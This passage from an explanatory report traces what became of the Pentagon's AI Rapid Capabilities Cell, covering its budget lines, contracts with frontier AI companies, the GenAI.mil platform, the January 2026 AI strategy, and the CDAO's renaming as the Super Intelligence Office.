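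The 2026 budget request for Alpha-1 also includes work much like the cell's own pilots. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* lists an effort called "Frontier AI" within Project 773, which provides shared AI and autonomy services. Frontier AI staff would work with generative AI companies and combatant commands on rapid prototypes, set criteria for accepting new pilots, and help the department buy commercial models in bulk for networks at several levels of classification. Plumb had given the cell much the same tasks in December 2024. The Pentagon was therefore still seeking money for this kind of work in mid-2025, whether or not the cell was to do it.

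Not all of the money in Alpha-1 goes to the cell, or even to the CDAO. The line also pays for data labelling, simulation, computer vision and a cloud system for US and allied forces, which includes a network supporting operations in Ukraine. Project 773 involves the CDAO, the DIU and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. Most of the money used to be in a line that carried the CDAO's name, but it is now in a shared line, and the office's influence over it depends more on Michael and on the office's partners.

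Some much larger Pentagon funding requests have little to do with the office's budget. The fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI across the department, according to MeriTalk, but that covers uncrewed aircraft and other systems that the CDAO does not buy. For 2027 the Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million in 2026 and about 37 times the full request for Alpha-1. Nearly all of the $54.6 billion would have to come from outside the regular budget.

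The DIU has also gained money while narrowing its work. Its main research budget line was $134.8 million in fiscal 2025. For 2026, Congress provided $140 million in the regular budget, and the Pentagon added $1.7 billion from the July 2025 law. The 2027 request is $522.6 million, much less than the 2026 total but almost four times the regular 2026 amount.

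## Did the cell's work continue, change its name or get absorbed?

By June 2025 Jonathan Elliott, the cell's deputy director at launch, was its acting director. SIGNAL Media's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production* reports that contracted teams were due to start building prototypes that month, and that Elliott wanted to deliver them within the year. The cell still planned four pilots drawn from Task Force Lima's 15 areas. Classification rules prevented Elliott from describing them in detail, but he mentioned complex logistics, financial analysis, audit and summarising data that analysts have no time to read.

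Elliott expected to learn from the prototypes even if they were far from finished. A logistics prototype, for example, would show whether generative AI had solved a particular problem. If it had, the cell could recommend the technology for military logistics in general and advise the department on how much computing power to buy and from whom. The cell would test each prototype repeatedly during development, partly to see whether it helped users or slowed them down.

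Alongside the prototypes, the cell planned to give any employee access to a general-purpose model for everyday work. Elliott told a conference on 4 June that desktop chatbots brought "massive productivity gains", according to MeriTalk. This plan led to GenAI.mil, the cell's best-documented product. In its later accounts of the cell, the Pentagon did not report how the four prototypes turned out, so they may be classified, unfinished or abandoned.

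### Agreements with four AI companies

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon may spend much less. Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, also gives $200 million as the ceiling of the company's contract. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) reports that OpenAI had received its award a month before the others, and that the total would reach $800 million only if the office took up every option.

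The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. In June, Elliott had called the same technology a "game-changing capability" for a department with so much data.

The cell's part in the agreements is uncertain. In its announcement, the CDAO (2025) says it used its own buying authority and does not mention the cell. It would still be surprising if the cell's staff had played no part, since bringing in frontier models was the cell's main purpose and the "Frontier AI" effort in the 2026 budget request involved the same kind of company. But the agreements are evidence only of what the parent office did.

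In July the department still had no single place for employees to use these models. The CDAO listed several ways to access them, including an Army service that offered a choice of language models, and models built into Advana and Maven.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, two days before the cell's first anniversary. The platform offers commercial generative AI to about three million service members, civilians and contractors. It started with one product, Google's Gemini for Government, which the department cleared for sensitive but unclassified information.

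The CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) credits the launch to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell "within the War Department's Office of Research & Engineering". The wording leaves out the CDAO but does not show that the cell had left it, because the CDAO had itself been part of that office, under Emil Michael, the under secretary, since August. The CDAO's *Jonathan Elliott*, an official biography from the same month, also places the cell in the CDAO.

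Radha Plumb's approach was to try tools, assess them and then expand their use. GenAI.mil reversed that order. Michael wanted to give everyone the tools and let them discover uses. Shortly before the launch, he told reporters that he would "put the capability in front of you" and compared the change to the arrival of touchscreen phones, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*.

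The work was under way before the office changed hands. Elliott had described a general-purpose tool for every employee in June, and the office had its agreement with Google in July. The launch came four months after the realignment, and Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, has said the new structure let the office move "much more quickly". Michael's backing may well have made a launch on this scale possible.

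Use of the platform grew quickly. In September 2026 James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI almost every day. He said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the administration took office, mostly through models built in-house. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) also reports plans to offer frontier models on secret and top-secret networks.

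A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total. One figure may have been out of date, or the officials may have counted users differently. Even the lower figure is more than half the workforce. Neither measures how much the platform improved anyone's work, which the cell's assessment step was supposed to establish.

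### The platform's suppliers

Gemini was the only commercial model family on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT on 9 February, but the Pentagon did not make it available until 31 August, when it also added xAI's Grok. Both can handle sensitive unclassified information.

Anthropic's Claude was also on the original list. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the company insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use any model it bought for all "lawful purposes". In early 2026 it declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and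 in late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless". Claude was not among the models added to the platform a few days later.

The department has more suppliers to choose from for classified work. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI on classified networks, according to Dallas Express' *Pentagon Strikes Major Deals With OpenAI, NVIDIA And 5 More AI Leaders* (2026).

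### The January 2026 AI strategy

A month after the launch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made GenAI.mil a priority for the whole department. His AI strategy, released on 12 January 2026, made the platform one of the CDAO's seven "pace-setting projects". GenAI.mil was already running, while the other six were new to the public. Federal News Network describes them:

- Swarm Forge concerns teams of people and machines.
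- Agent Network puts AI agents into command-and-control systems such as Maven.
- Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation and testing with AI.
- Open Arsenal shortens the time between gathering intelligence and turning it into something the forces can use.
- Project Grant aims to make deterrence more responsive, with results that officials can interpret.
- Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for office work.

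Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's new head, said the projects would also help the office refine how it delivers AI and identify obstacles. As an example, he cited a buying system designed "to build [aircraft] carriers in 10 years, not AI systems in six months", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*. Task Force Lima had made much the same complaint in 2024.

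Hegseth went further than the task force in trying to remove such obstacles. He set up a team under Michael with power to waive any requirement not fixed by law and take remaining problems to the deputy secretary. He counted slow testing and evaluation among the barriers, although Plumb had presented safety testing as a way to move faster. According to DefenseScoop, the strategy also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, the principle at issue in the dispute with Anthropic.

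The strategy grouped the department's AI work into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations. Vincent (2025) had already reported in December that Michael intended to supply commercial AI to users in three similar categories. By the spring, the CDAO had mission areas with the same names as the strategy's groups, each under a deputy chief.

### What happened to the name

The cell's name began to disappear from the office's senior posts at about the same time. In December 2025, Elliott's biography called him the cell's director; he had previously been its acting director. GovConWire's *How DOW’s AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (2026) still used that title in mid-March, but the article is weak evidence because it promotes a conference and reuses Elliott's remarks from the previous June.

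By April the CDAO had rewritten its biography, *Jonathan Elliott*. The new version identifies him as deputy chief for the enterprise mission area and lists "founding Director" of the cell among his previous posts. It also credits him with launching GenAI.mil and says his team is developing Autonomy.mil, a platform for sharing data and models for autonomous systems.

Elliott had apparently left the new post by September 2026, when the CDAO's *Leadership* page listed David Jin as acting deputy chief for the enterprise mission area. Jin had previously led the GenAI.mil rollout. The page listed other deputies for the warfighter and intelligence mission areas, but no director of the cell.

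The best evidence that the cell survived is its web page, which still described its work in the present tense in July 2026. The page uses "DoW", so someone had edited it since the name Department of War came into use in September 2025. But its account of the cell's plans dates from the launch, and organisations often leave old pages online. A small team could also have kept the name without a director senior enough for the leadership page. The cell may therefore have survived, but its web page is weaker evidence than the changes in Elliott's job.

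A simple change of name is less likely. The enterprise mission area does more than the cell did, including the work on Autonomy.mil, and the cell's original list included eight warfighting areas that do not obviously belong in an enterprise division. Another possible successor is the GenAI.mil Task Force, which the CDAO created to speed adoption of the platform. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the task force was already streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. The task force took on part of the cell's job, but there is no sign that it was the same team renamed.

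Absorption fits the evidence best. In December, the biography listed Elliott's office, the cell, as responsible for leading the department's adoption of frontier AI and giving troops access to it through experiments. In April, it listed almost the same duties for him as head of the enterprise mission area. The responsibility seems to have moved with him, and his successor came from the cell's main project. This is an inference from titles and duties, because none of these pages mentions an order closing, merging or renaming the cell.

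Wider changes in the office suggest the same thing. The cell was to hand its proven tools to a directorate for "scaled capabilities". By September 2026 the leadership page listed no deputy for scaled capabilities either, and the directorate's former acting head was running the War Data Platform. The office appears to have replaced Plumb's two stages with divisions that can take a product from trial to general use. If so, GenAI.mil could have stayed with the team that built it, and the office would have had no need to keep the cell as a separate unit.

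### Which of the cell's functions can be traced

The enterprise mission area may not have taken over all four of the cell's original functions. Public evidence of what happened to them is stronger for some than for others.

| Original function | Later trace | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots in warfighting and office work | Prototypes due to start in June 2025; a similar "Frontier AI" effort in the 2026 budget request | Partial: the type of work continued, but the four pilots have no published results |
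| Computing power and sandboxes | Agreements on classified networks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the four planned sandbox partners | Weak: nothing connects these agreements to the sandboxes |
| A way in for companies | Tradewinds, the DIU and new calls for proposals, including one for Swarm Forge | Clear, but the main routes existed before the cell |
| Users trying out frontier models | GenAI.mil | Strong: the Pentagon credited the cell |

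The fourth function grew far beyond its original scale. In 2024 Elliott talked of thousands of users at most, but GenAI.mil later had well over a million. However, GenAI.mil gives people finished commercial products, while the planned exercises involved models still in development.

The cell's warfighting pilots are the hardest to trace. Agent Network fits the cell's early interest in command and control but may have started separately. If the pilots continued, they could now be in the warfighter mission area, outside the division Elliott went on to lead.

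The computing shortage that the sandboxes were meant to ease remains. "We don't have the capacity," Stanley said in September 2026. He wanted the department to choose the right size of model for each task to reduce running costs. It is not clear whether the cell finished its estimate of the department's needs.

The link is clearer for safety testing because of the people involved. Elliott and Jin both led the CDAO's work on assessing AI before they ran the enterprise mission area, and Jin helped develop the department's method for evaluating large language models. Given their experience, the division probably understands testing, but that does not show how thoroughly the department tests the models on GenAI.mil.

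### From CDAO to Super Intelligence Office

The parent office soon lost its own name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the order covers official documents, communications, websites and job titles. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

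The White House argued that the new term would commit the government to developing the technology faster than its adversaries. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts consider the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate. The order does not change existing AI law, because only Congress can do that.

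On 13 November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) and moved its website from AI.mil to SI.mil. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports the department's assurance that existing programmes, calls for proposals and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". The article lists Maven and the War Data Platform among the programmes the office supports, but not the cell. Stanley said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", which the cell had set out to build.

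The assurance makes it unlikely that GenAI.mil or any other running programme ended with the change of name. It does not show whether the cell was still a separate team by then. If it was, the order would have required it to drop "AI" from its title too, so not finding the old name after November would not prove that the team had closed.

The new website makes the question harder to answer. In September the leadership page still listed the names and duties of the three mission-area deputies and the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform. By late November it listed only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran Maven and that several other senior posts were vacant.

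Savan Kong, the former Pentagon official who had objected to the silence over Maven, accepted that new leaders reorganise their offices, but complained that removing the information "makes a hard transition even harder". He and others told Vincent that companies, Congress and the troops who rely on the office's tools need to know who is accountable for them. A former military official added that secrecy increased the risk of someone misusing AI, because the technology is now part of so many military networks.

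The Pentagon had published the same posts two months earlier, though it could have security reasons for withholding some names now. Outsiders can no longer check who leads the enterprise mission area or whether it still exists.
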